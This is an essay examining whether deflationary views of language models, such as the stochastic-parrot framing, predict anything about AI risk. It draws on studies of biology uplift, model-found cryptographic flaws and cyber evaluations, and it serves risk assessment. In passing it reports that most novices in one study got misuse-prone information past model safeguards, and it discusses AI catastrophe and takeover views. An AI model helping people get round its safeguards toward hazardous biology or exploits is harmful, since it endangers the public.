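Block's paper contains a good example, ELIZA, a program of about two hundred lines that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. ELIZA searches for keywords and ranks "father" above "everybody", so "My father is afraid of everybody" might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Anyone who has read the program can guess, without trying it, that "My father has stopped breathing" would get a similar reply. Many pleasant conversations with ELIZA wouldn't be a good reason to expect a better one.

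The same point in terms of probability is that if M is a claim about mechanism and S is success at an untested task, M is evidence about S only if

P(S | M) ≠ P(S | not M)

Blockhead is defined as giving sensible replies, so learning that it is a lookup machine doesn't change anyone's estimate of how well it will reply. ELIZA's mechanism, however, makes success at almost anything beyond small talk very unlikely.

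How a model produces its answers matters because many dangerous tasks are impossible to test directly. Evaluators won't let a model attack a real power grid, for example, so they have to extrapolate from milder tests. Two models with the same score on those tests may perform very differently on the dangerous task if one has learned a method and the other has memorised answers. Zimmerman and colleagues reject the strong parrot hypothesis, but they agree with the sceptics that plausible output alone doesn't reveal the process that produced it.

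The reply therefore saves a weaker version of the argument: "the model cannot cause H" becomes "the model is less likely to succeed at whatever H requires, to the extent that this differs from what it has done so far". How much less likely depends on how well people understand the mechanism. ELIZA's rules fit on a few pages, but researchers understand only fragments of how a large language model works. The claim must also hold for the whole system, including its post-training and tools. Finally, a system's success at a task refutes any argument from mechanism that it can't do that task.

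There is also a difference between being unreliable and being harmless. Suppose a model succeeds at some unfamiliar task only 1% of the time, and that its attempts are independent of each other. The chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A 1% success rate isn't much comfort when failures have no consequences and a program can recognise a success, as when software tries to break into a computer, but it is much more reassuring when each failure is expensive or deadly. Smith jokes in the Noahpinion essay that he hopes terrorists will take weapons advice from chatbots, because the made-up parts would probably blow them up. The calculation also assumes that the model can succeed at all. If a hard limit prevents it from doing the task, the model will fail all three hundred attempts.

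Some harms don't require a program to perform well. Block remarked that Blockhead converses better than anyone should expect of a human, since people misread sentences, get bored and ramble. He suggested that a small stock of prepared conversations and some of ELIZA's tricks might do about as well as most people. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to ELIZA in private. Someone sending a million fraudulent emails needs only a few readers to engage with a program as she did.

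### Doubting language models and doubting AI risk

Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion covers only language models. To conclude that AI in general is safe, someone would also have to show that no other kind of system will have capacity X. Neither Smith nor Tayyar Madabushi claims this. Smith writes on Noahpinion that AGI "might kill us" if it ever exists, and Tayyar Madabushi allows that a completely different technology might pose an existential risk, although he sees no sign of one. A commenter on Smith's essay complained that people in AI safety worried about how fast the field was moving and how hard the systems were to control, and that hardly any of them thought the chatbots of the day would destroy humanity.

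Computer scientists who are sceptical of language models can still disagree about the danger of AI. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, has called language models "randomized parrots". Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, doubts that predicting text can lead to human-level intelligence and favours systems that learn how the physical world works and use that knowledge to plan. Both expect far more capable AI to arrive by other routes. But Russell thinks a highly capable machine with a badly chosen objective could be catastrophic, while LeCun thinks engineers can design objectives and guardrails that keep such machines under control. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which collects experts' guesses at the probability of an AI catastrophe, puts LeCun's at 0% and that of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, at about 50%.

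People also give different reasons for dismissing AI risk. Häggström presents a classification that includes "fizzlers", who think superintelligence won't happen, "how-skeptics", who think it couldn't take over, and "why-skeptics", who think it wouldn't want to. Someone who holds the interpolation claim may be a fizzler about language models but not about AI in general. LeCun isn't a fizzler, because he expects very capable machines, but he isn't afraid of them.

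Survey evidence also suggests that seeing AI as a tool doesn't determine whether someone worries about its risks. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The groups disagreed about how important AI safety is, but 78% of all the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many of the experts were unfamiliar with specific ideas from AI safety, so some of the disagreement may come from not knowing the arguments.

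### The parrot image and the demand for regulation

A description can affect risk even if it's a poor guide to what a system can do, because voters and officials act on it. Kempt and Lavie worry that people who think of language models as parrots will see less need to regulate or limit them. They offer this as a possibility, without data. The Bath press release shows how the reasoning might go, since it moves from a finding about how models solve tasks to the advice that regulating for existential threats would be premature.

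Some evidence suggests that metaphors influence policy, though the effect may be modest. *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of 55 analogies for AI, including the stochastic parrot, describes a 2011 experiment in which people read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Most people in both groups favoured tougher policing, but the majority was smaller in the "virus" group, which gave more weight to measures resembling public health policy.

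A deflationary description of AI can also increase the demand for regulation. Bender and colleagues introduced the term "stochastic parrot" in a paper that urged caution about building larger models. The Institute for Law & AI describes lawsuits in which plaintiffs argued that companies that make image generators had infringed copyright, calling the systems "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of their training images. That description is close to the storage claim.

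## Whether deflationary views can be shown false

In her May 2026 Medium update, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, Emily Bender wrote that "stochastic parrot" is a description, not an empirical hypothesis. In her view, then, no experiment can disprove it, but it is unfair to call it unfalsifiable because that criticism applies only to hypotheses. Margaret Mitchell, another author of the 2021 paper, had narrowed the phrase two months earlier in a post called *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*. She applies it to language models but not to the larger AI systems that companies build around them.

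Bender's description of language models as stochastic parrots can usefully remind readers that the text has no author, even if it predicts nothing. But a forecast has to make some outcomes more likely than others. Suppose one model produces a working method for breaking into a bank's network and another produces nonsense. If "stochastic parrot" describes both equally well, the bank's security staff learn nothing about their risk from hearing a model called one. So the phrase, as Bender uses it, can't be the first premise of an argument that models are safe. Anyone who says "it's only a stochastic parrot" to reassure people is using the phrase as a hypothesis, and has to accept that a test could prove them wrong. Bender and her co-authors used the phrase as a warning, so this problem mostly affects arguments by people who borrowed it.

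Mitchell's restriction also limits what the phrase can predict, because many of the feared harms involve whole systems, and what a model can't do alone is little guide to what a system containing it can do. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) is less helpful. It argues that models can't check their claims against reality unless other systems augment them, "which only proves the point". That may be a fair remark about the model alone, but it is useless as a guide to risk, because failure without tools and success with tools both count in its favour.

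Some parts of the 2021 passage can be checked, such as the statement that a model's text is not grounded in any model of the world or of the reader's state of mind. Salvaggio, who is sympathetic to the paper, defends it line by line. Salvaggio argues that when a chatbot looks up whether a train has left, the timetable reaches the model as more text, so nothing changes at the level of meaning. This argument protects the claim only by giving up any prediction about whether the chatbot will be right about the train. Salvaggio finds the part about the reader hardest to accept, because developers use human feedback to tune the text to an imagined reader.

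### Revisions that predict and revisions that only absorb

Changing a theory to protect it is sometimes legitimate. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos pointed out that scientists rarely abandon a theory after one failed prediction, and are often right not to. They keep its core and change a supporting assumption. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They calculated where to look, and in 1846 they found Neptune. If they had only said that some unknown influence was at work, they would have saved the theory but discovered nothing. Lakatos called a line of research progressive if its revisions keep predicting new things that turn out to be true, and degenerating if they only explain away failed predictions.

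The table applies his distinction to the four deflationary claims.

| Claim | What would count against it | A revision that only absorbs the failure | A revision that predicts something new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Correct answers to far more questions than the model has room to store | It stores fragments too, of any size | It stores fragments above a stated length, so a search of the training text will find them in the output |
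| Interpolation | Reliable success on new problems whose structure differs from the training examples | Something similar must have been in the training data | Success will fall with distance from the training data, on a measure fixed beforehand |
| Meaning | A system that learns only from text passes a test that supposedly requires meaning | The test didn't require meaning after all | Text-only systems will fail a different, named test that systems with other kinds of data pass |
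| Mirroring | Stable aims that match no person or character in the training text | Somebody must have written about such a character | Removing texts about that kind of character will remove the behaviour |

The second revision in each row is riskier for the defender, so it is more useful to someone assessing a model. A sceptic who names a measure of distance could tell a safety evaluator which untested tasks the model will probably fail.

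People can also avoid a refutation by switching claims. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a forum post, separates seven claims that share the parrot label and complains that critics who lose on one can move to another without admitting it. One of the seven is that a model can't revise its beliefs because its weights are fixed after training. GPT-3 could already pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, but some critics answered that updating without changing weights is only simulated updating. That answer implies no prediction about what the model will fail to do. The post also lists claims that no demonstration could refute, such as that reasoning requires a soul or that society must hold a reasoner accountable. The accountability claim may still matter to a court deciding who is to blame for a chatbot's advice.

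In *on flocks*, Salvaggio proposes describing agents as "stochastic flocks" instead of parrots, and cites an Anthropic executive's diagram of how the company's coding agents work as support. This revision is progressive if it leads someone to predict a failure they would otherwise have missed.

### Three plus five

Bender and Koller made an unusually clear prediction in an appendix to their 2020 paper. They gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and had it continue them five times. Four continuations gave the answers seven, six, ten and five, and the other gave no number. Bender and Koller concluded that GPT-2 could not do the sum, and said they would argue the same of "any pure LM", meaning any model that learns only by predicting text.

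Another appendix covers the bear attack. In the prompt, a man called Robinson is being chased by a bear, has only some sticks, and asks a survivalist for help. GPT-2's advice included punching the bear with a stick and running to the store, placing the sticks over his head so that his heart would stop, and strapping them to his chest. Of the pairs of characters that Bender and Koller tried, this one gave the best results. When they replaced the survivalist with Crocodile Dundee, the advice was "Just hug it and die." They noted that GPT-2 had learned which words go with bears and sticks, and attributed the useless advice to the fact that it hadn't learned what the words meant.

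The arithmetic prediction was wrong. Any current chatbot can add three and five, but chatbots have had training beyond text prediction, so a base model is a fairer test. Bender and Koller had named the DROP benchmark as the kind of task that requires meaning. Its questions are about a paragraph of text and often require adding or counting. Zimmerman and colleagues list a score of 79.7 for the base version of Llama-3-70B, almost the same as GPT-4's 80.9.

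The bear question is harder to score, since nobody agreed beforehand what would count as good advice. Current chatbots give sensible answers, such as backing away slowly and using the sticks to look bigger. But the octopus had seen only two islanders' messages, whereas a language model's training text includes advice from people who know about bears. A good answer is therefore weaker evidence against the octopus argument than it may seem.

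One way to defend the 2020 paper is to say that the test gave the model more than form. Testers often show a base model a few solved problems before the real one, and Bender and Koller allow that a prompt which declares what a form stands for may do this. This defence implies that a base model will fail at small sums without the solved examples. That is false, because large base models can complete "Three plus five equals" without them.

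Another response is that small sums don't require meaning. Bender and Koller, to their credit, gave a similar response about translation in advance. Some systems learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without matched translations. Bender and Koller wrote that if these became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, that would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might then turn out that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. The same response works for any test, so a person who relies on it can't also use the meaning claim to predict what a text-only model will fail at.

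*To Dissect an Octopus* gives a third answer, that the scenarios are "illustrative, not diagnostic". On this reading, the octopus helps explain the difference between form and meaning, and was never a way to measure understanding. Later successes then don't count against the argument, but GPT-2's failures no longer support it. It's also hard to read the phrase "any pure LM" as mere illustration.

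Bender's 2026 statement is closer to this third answer than to the arithmetic appendix. She remains critical of the models. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* reports that her 2025 book with Hanna calls them "souped-up autocomplete" and rejects words such as "understanding" and "belief" for them. Mitchell, by contrast, co-wrote a 2025 paper advising against autonomous agents on safety grounds, and the post reads it as accepting that models can do far more than parrot. The 2020 definition of meaning, as a link between words and communicative intents, is unaffected because it never depended on whether models could do arithmetic. But people can no longer expect models to be harmless on the grounds that text prediction can't teach them to add.

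### When a failure counts

GPT-2 may have given wrong answers because it couldn't add, or because "Three plus five equals" looked like a line from a story and the most likely continuation was more story. Linguists call an underlying ability competence and what someone does on a particular occasion performance. A tired accountant who gets a sum wrong has the competence but performs badly.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, use this distinction to examine what they call the robustness strategy, a common way of arguing that a model lacks some mental capacity. It runs roughly as follows:

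1. If a model has capacity C, it should do well on every kind of task for which C is enough.
2. The model fails at one of these tasks.
3. So C is probably not the best explanation of its successes elsewhere.

They compare it to a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but scores no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor would reasonably suspect that the student had memorised the answers.

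Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the strategy can work, but argue that a failure often has another explanation. Models became notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to its letters, so the mistake probably comes from the form of the input rather than an inability to count.

People also make predictable mistakes that nobody takes as proof that they can't think. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, forgetting that it was Noah. Early and smaller models often did the same. In an old riddle, a surgeon turns out to be a boy's mother, and models have given that answer even when the riddle is changed to say that the mother is dead. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that people and models may both match the question too quickly to a familiar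 answer.

Another difficulty is deciding how far a question must differ from the training data to count as new, especially since people also do better on familiar puzzles. The last problem is deciding which features of a human ability are essential to it. For example, people usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts a belief, but something that lacks this discomfort might still have beliefs.

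These are good reasons for caution about a single failure, but people can also use them to excuse any failure. Lakatos's test is as useful for judging these explanations as it is for judging the sceptics' claims. The token explanation of "strawberry" predicts that a model will count the letters better if someone types them with spaces in between, which anyone can try. Calling a mistake a performance error without being able to say what would fix it accommodates the failure without making a testable prediction.

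The distinction between competence and performance also affects how reassuring it should be when a model fails at a dangerous task. An evaluator who sees one failure has measured the model's performance with one prompt and one set of tools. If the model has the competence, somebody else may find a prompt that brings it out. But a competence that nobody can bring out does no harm, so it is much more reassuring if skilled people have tried many approaches and the model has failed each time.

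### Explaining the behaviour away

Grzankowski and colleagues call the other strategy etiological. Those who use it cite facts about how a model came to produce its text, such as its training on word prediction or its many matrix multiplications, to argue that we can't infer a mind from its clever behaviour. Some argue that these facts make mental states unnecessary to explain the behaviour, and others that they rule mental states out, as when Bender and colleagues argued that a model's text can't involve the reader's state of mind because the model never shared thoughts with a listener.

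To show that a mental explanation is unnecessary, a sceptic first needs another explanation that competes with it. An explanation in terms of brain cells doesn't usually compete with the statement that someone left the room because she was angry. Similarly, saying that a model predicts the next word doesn't rule out reasoning, since it might predict the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" by reasoning. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that mental and non-mental explanations can compete in some cases. If a model says it is in pain, its training on human descriptions of pain is plausibly enough to explain the words.

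The rival explanation must also be the better one, and Grzankowski and colleagues object that "it just predicts the next token" fits any output. It explains a wrong answer as well as a correct one, so it predicts neither. The claim that the model can work out what other people believe at least implies success on other tasks of the same kind. A sceptic might reply that the next-token explanation predicts failure when testers alter the task slightly. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this prediction comes from a further hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns. Training on prediction, they argue, is compatible with both that hypothesis and its opposite.

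They also find the second version weak. A sceptic has to show that a model doesn't represent its reader, which is difficult when human feedback has rewarded the model for text that readers prefer. The sceptic must also show that the missing history is necessary for understanding, and cognitive scientists haven't settled what understanding requires.

Grzankowski and colleagues go a little too far if they mean that knowing how a model was trained never helps to predict its behaviour. A detailed account of the training can help, as in the invented-language study by Zimmerman and colleagues, although knowing only that the model predicts tokens does not.

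### Stories with impossible spelling

The study gave language models instructions that conflicted with the usual patterns of text. It used GPT-4o, OLMo, a base version of Llama, and Qwen with and without written reasoning. In one experiment, the researchers asked for an ordinary English story of about twenty sentences. In another, they listed rare pairs of letters in the prompt but still asked for ordinary English. In a third, they described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. If models only repeat what is in the prompt, the second and third requests should have produced similar amounts of the rare pairs.

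The table gives the median share of letter pairs in each story that came from the list, after the researchers removed extra material such as English commentary.

| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs listed, ordinary story | Pairs used as a language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |

Llama did much worse. In its unedited output, the median share in the third condition was only 0.04%, which the researchers couldn't reliably distinguish from the share in the second condition.

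A second set of rules required an extra, irrelevant verb beside each main verb, with the ending -qw. When the prompt also required the extra verb to be unrelated in meaning, every model produced less similar pairs. The hardest tasks were translations between invented languages. In one, -qw marks the past tense in the first language but the future in the second, so copying the endings gives the wrong answer. This task combined about fifteen rules, and all the models came closer to the correct answer than random strings did. Another task had about seventeen rules and an answer that shared no characters with the prompt. The median overlap with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.65 for Qwen with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama.

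Zimmerman and colleagues had predicted some of this from the models' training. They expected that merely listing the rare pairs would leave some trace in the ordinary stories, and it did in every model. They also expected worse results when familiar characters were unavailable. So an account based on text prediction can predict results correctly if it specifies which habits the training produces.

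The study has several weaknesses. A copying error meant that the second story condition used two prompt wordings instead of three, and the prompts differed in more than the one instruction. Beating random strings is a weak test. To check that the models hadn't seen the tasks before, the researchers searched eight training collections for 19 phrases. They found only one, in unrelated contexts, but GPT-4o's training data isn't public. Llama, the model closest to the "pure LM" of 2020, gave the weakest evidence, so the results are much stronger evidence against the idea that current products only follow surface patterns than against the idea that text prediction alone has severe limits.

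### What would count against understanding

Zimmerman and colleagues wanted to show that models can sometimes follow the meaning of an instruction, so one clear success was enough. They point out that a failure doesn't prove that a model hadn't represented the rule. This is a sound way to refute the claim that models never follow an instruction's meaning, but it can't support the claim that models generally understand, because no result could have counted against that.

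Some defenders of language models risk the same problem. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) considers a model that uses language well enough to pass the Turing test but doesn't fit minimalist syntax, a theory of grammar that grew out of Chomsky's work. The paper responds, "so much the worse for minimalist syntax". This is reasonable up to a point, since a theory of language should account for something that uses language well. But people who reject every theory that a model fails to fit are protecting the model from criticism, just as a sceptic protects the stochastic-parrot view.

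Sceptics have changed their minds about tests too. Kempt and Lavie describe proposals to abandon the Turing test as a benchmark for intelligence because good statistical guessing could pass it. Block objected to the test in 1981, long before any language model could pass it, so it would be unfair to dismiss these proposals as moving the goalposts.

Grzankowski and colleagues, who favour attributing some simple beliefs and desires to models, concede that a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors would be strong evidence against a mental capacity, but they don't say how bad the pattern would have to be. Someone who thinks a model understands addition could predict that it will still get at least 95% of sums right when the numbers are longer, the wording is unfamiliar or the question includes an irrelevant fact. If it fell well short, and neither clearer prompts nor room to write out its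 working helped, that person should give up the claim. A sceptic could name the score they expect on the same questions before anyone runs the test.

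## Whether models can produce new hazardous knowledge

People who doubt that chatbots are dangerous often say that a chatbot can't give an attacker any information a search engine wouldn't. This prediction is clear enough to test, and researchers did so first with written questions about biology and then in a laboratory. In 2026, results from mathematics and computer security gave more reason to doubt it.

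Even if a model only gives back published text, the argument Noah Smith used in his 2023 essay still depends on the premise that a determined person can find the same text without a model. That premise is weaker than it looks. Readers find much less in a library without a catalogue, even if it holds the same books. Someone using a search engine also has to know what to search for and which of several conflicting pages to believe.

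### What a model adds to a web search

Marginal risk, the harm that a model adds beyond existing tools, can be written as a formula. Suppose that N people attempt some harmful act, that each succeeds with probability p, and that each success does an amount of harm L. If the subscript 1 means "with the model" and 0 means "without it", the marginal risk is

L × (N₁p₁ − N₀p₀)

The search-engine argument is about p, the chance that an attempt succeeds. If a model tells people only what they could have found anyway, p₁ should be close to p₀. But a model can also change N, the number of people who try. If 100 people try something with a 2% chance of success, two succeed on average. If a convenient chatbot tempts 300 people to try, six succeed on average, even though none of them has become more skilled.

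The result also depends on which tools count as existing ones. If evaluators compare each new model only with the one before it, each improvement can look small. But if ten models in a row each raise the chance of success by 20% over the previous one, the total increase is about sixfold (1.2¹⁰). The main biology trials avoid this problem because their comparison groups had the internet but no AI tools.

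What a model adds also depends on the kind of knowledge a person needs. A home brewer might look up the right temperature for a yeast, which is a public fact. If a batch turns sour, the brewer might need to combine a textbook, forum posts and a description of the smell to find the cause. The brewer might also discover that a wild yeast nobody has studied makes better beer. The same three kinds of knowledge exist for dangerous subjects, and the deflationary claims have different implications for each.

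| Kind of knowledge | Storage claim | Interpolation claim |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a public fact | Allows it | Allows it |
| Assembling scattered facts and troubleshooting with them | Allows it only if someone has already written down the combination | Allows it when the problem resembles familiar ones |
| Discovering something nobody knows | Rules it out | Rules out reliable success far from known results |

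So a person can hold the interpolation claim and still worry that a model will help an amateur through a difficult procedure. The claim conflicts only with discoveries far from what is already known, and an unknown fact can lie very close to known ones. For example, a long program may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. If it is a common kind of mistake, a model that has seen thousands of examples should be good at spotting it.

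### Answering questions about viruses

Most of the evidence about assembling facts comes from biology, where researchers measure "uplift", how much better people do with a model than without one. RAND, an American research institute, and OpenAI published early comparisons in 2024, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from the models of the time. Those models are long out of date. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the studies were text-based. Participants wrote plans or looked things up, but did no lab work.

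In 2025, Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of practical troubleshooting in virology experiments. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best reasoning model beat 94% of expert virologists on it, even in the experts' own specialities. When Zhang and colleagues ran models on the test, each question listed between four and ten statements, and the model had to pick out every true one. Random guessing would get a four-statement question fully right once in 2⁴ = 16 attempts, and a ten-statement question once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

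Troubleshooting largely consists of matching a new problem to old ones, so a system that recombined virologists' writing well would be good at it. A sceptic may be right that the model was doing this.

A model's score doesn't measure how much a person gains from using it. Anthropic ran trials in which novices worked on planning tasks with and without its models. Zhang and colleagues report that the trials showed notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons and contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They also criticize earlier uplift studies as extremely small, some with 8 to 10 participants.

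Their own study used eight sets of difficult biology tasks. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, sometimes with models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had a science background and could program, worked on longer tasks, usually one each. Each of them had models either throughout or not at all. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. People with models were 4.16 times as accurate as people without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

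On four of the task sets, Zhang and colleagues also compared the novices with experts who had the internet but no AI. The novices with models did better than the experts on three. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the novices, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Participants also knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried.

About 90% of participants also reported little difficulty getting information with potential for misuse, despite the models' safeguards. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them, so the novices were missing some of the available help because they asked poor questions or rejected good answers. A more practised user might therefore gain more.

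### Novices at the bench

Hong and colleagues tested whether this kind of help carries over to physical work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

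The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance.

This result is too imprecise to show that the models were useless. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting success to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to succeed. Because the work proved much harder than they expected, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

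Smaller measures mostly favoured the model group. In growing cells, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. More of the model group also reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact and estimated that a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So models probably give a modest benefit rather than a very large one, at least to novices using the models of mid-2025.

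The details fit the interpolation claim fairly well. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, which is a standard procedure. They did worse on a task that required analysing particular DNA sequences and recommending materials. They often got both wrong, and the novices couldn't easily tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because some laboratory skills are easier to copy from a video than from text. People with models also lost confidence in them over the weeks, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

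The two studies are compatible because Zhang and colleagues measured answers, while Hong and colleagues measured whether people could use answers to do physical work. Inferring danger directly from a model's score on the Virology Capabilities Test ignores whether people can do that work. The skilled forecasters and subject experts whom Hong's group surveyed seem to have made a similar mistake, since they expected 27% of the model group to finish.

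But the laboratory trial offers little reassurance that models won't increase N, the number of people who try. Hong and colleagues paid their participants to take part, so the trial couldn't measure whether access to a model leads more people to try. More of the model group did begin the individual tasks, which suggests that models make it easier to start.

### New mathematics and weaker codes

The lookup-table view predicts that a language model cannot make progress on a problem nobody has solved. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts…* (2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had attempted about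 4,000 research problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Progress on any of these problems that nobody had already solved is evidence against the lookup-table view.

Most mathematics is harmless, but encryption relies on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve in practice. So the release alarmed some of the world's leading cryptographers, as The Information's *OpenAI's Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported. Birch (2026) noticed in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that cryptography was conspicuously absent from OpenAI's list.

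A model had already found one such weakness by then. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used the company's model Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in HAWK, a method for signing digital documents. HAWK was designed to withstand quantum computers and was a candidate for an American government standard. Experts had reviewed it for two years. In about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, the model found an attack that effectively halves the strength of its keys. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times less. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. Birch reports that nobody was using HAWK yet, and that its designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew it from the competition.

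The model's supervisor knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in the relevant branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on matters such as how to keep track of ideas. The same model also made the best known attack on a weakened form of AES, a widely used encryption method, 200 to 800 times faster. This attack covers seven of AES's ten rounds of scrambling and is still far too slow to use, so it doesn't threaten anyone's data.

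In November, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, made it cheaper to attack 1,024-bit RSA keys, an older form of the encryption system. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

In the most serious case, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. They are moving their own systems to such standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They withheld their methods, so outsiders can't judge how far the discoveries went beyond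 published work.

The natural baseline for results like these is what human researchers would have found, and how soon, rather than a web search, since no website had the answer. HAWK's reviewers might have found the flaw eventually, or the scheme might have become a standard first. Under this baseline, marginal risk can also be negative. If defenders find a weakness and replace the method before anyone exploits it, people are safer than if it had stayed hidden. Anthropic and OpenAI give this as a reason for testing their models on cryptography, though the benefit depends on defenders acting before an attacker finds the same weakness.

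### Flaws in software

In most computer break-ins, the attacker finds a mistake in a program and works out how to exploit it, rather than breaking the mathematics of encryption. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was so good at both steps that the company would give it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software first. Some people suspected that the announcement was marketing.

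Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assesses the public evidence by combining about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a flaw, and plotting the results over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

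The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use of its models to find flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with as much effort. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined. Epoch AI's researchers concluded that the model was excellent at finding flaws but that its predecessors had been very good too.

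The reviewers also reported that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite security researchers, although the model hadn't found any entirely new class of flaw. Someone who holds the interpolation claim should expect this result, but it offers little reassurance to the software's owner, because attackers can still exploit a familiar kind of flaw in an unexpected place.

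Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) gave a milder assessment, but it included one person's comment that the model could find more from a weaker prompt than earlier models, which lowers the barrier to entry. That affects both p and N in the marginal-risk formula. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of language models, doubted that the model amounted to general intelligence. But he called that question a red herring, because AI doesn't need general intelligence to cause harm.

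### Remixing

A sceptic can accept all these results and still say that the models are only remixing existing work, and the cryptographic results give this reply some support. Mythos Preview extensively reviewed published research before it found the flaw in HAWK. Human researchers had already proved that a certain kind of hidden pattern would make an attack possible, but they hadn't established whether one could feasibly be found. The AES attack improved on a long series of papers that used a similar technique.

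The model's first response to AES was to decline to look for an improvement, on the grounds that there was "nothing easy to find" in such a well-studied method. This is a fair summary of expert opinion, and presumably of the model's training text, so the response sounded like the repetition that the stochastic-parrot view predicts. A researcher then told the model to look for genuinely new ideas, and later repeated the instruction several times with growing impatience. Within days the model produced an idea that was not in the published attacks.

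*Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026), a paper on AI and code-breaking, disagrees with the sceptic and takes the view that agents already go beyond routine recombination and devise new techniques. Without an agreed measure of how much a result differs from earlier work, any result can be called a "remix", including most of what human mathematicians publish.

This disagreement matters less for a risk assessment than it seems. If the sceptic is right that the HAWK attack was a remix, then remixing is enough to defeat a scheme that survived two years of expert review, and the premise that dangerous discoveries require more than remixing is false. The sceptic can still describe the model as a remixer, but that description is no longer a reason to think the model can't make dangerous discoveries.

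If models recombine existing ideas, they should do best where a large literature supplies the parts, and they should rarely produce an idea unlike anything in print. This prediction may well be right, but it isn't very reassuring. Anthropic points out that many codes in current use have received less scrutiny than they deserve, and a model that recombines could try every known technique on all of them.

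### Search with a checker

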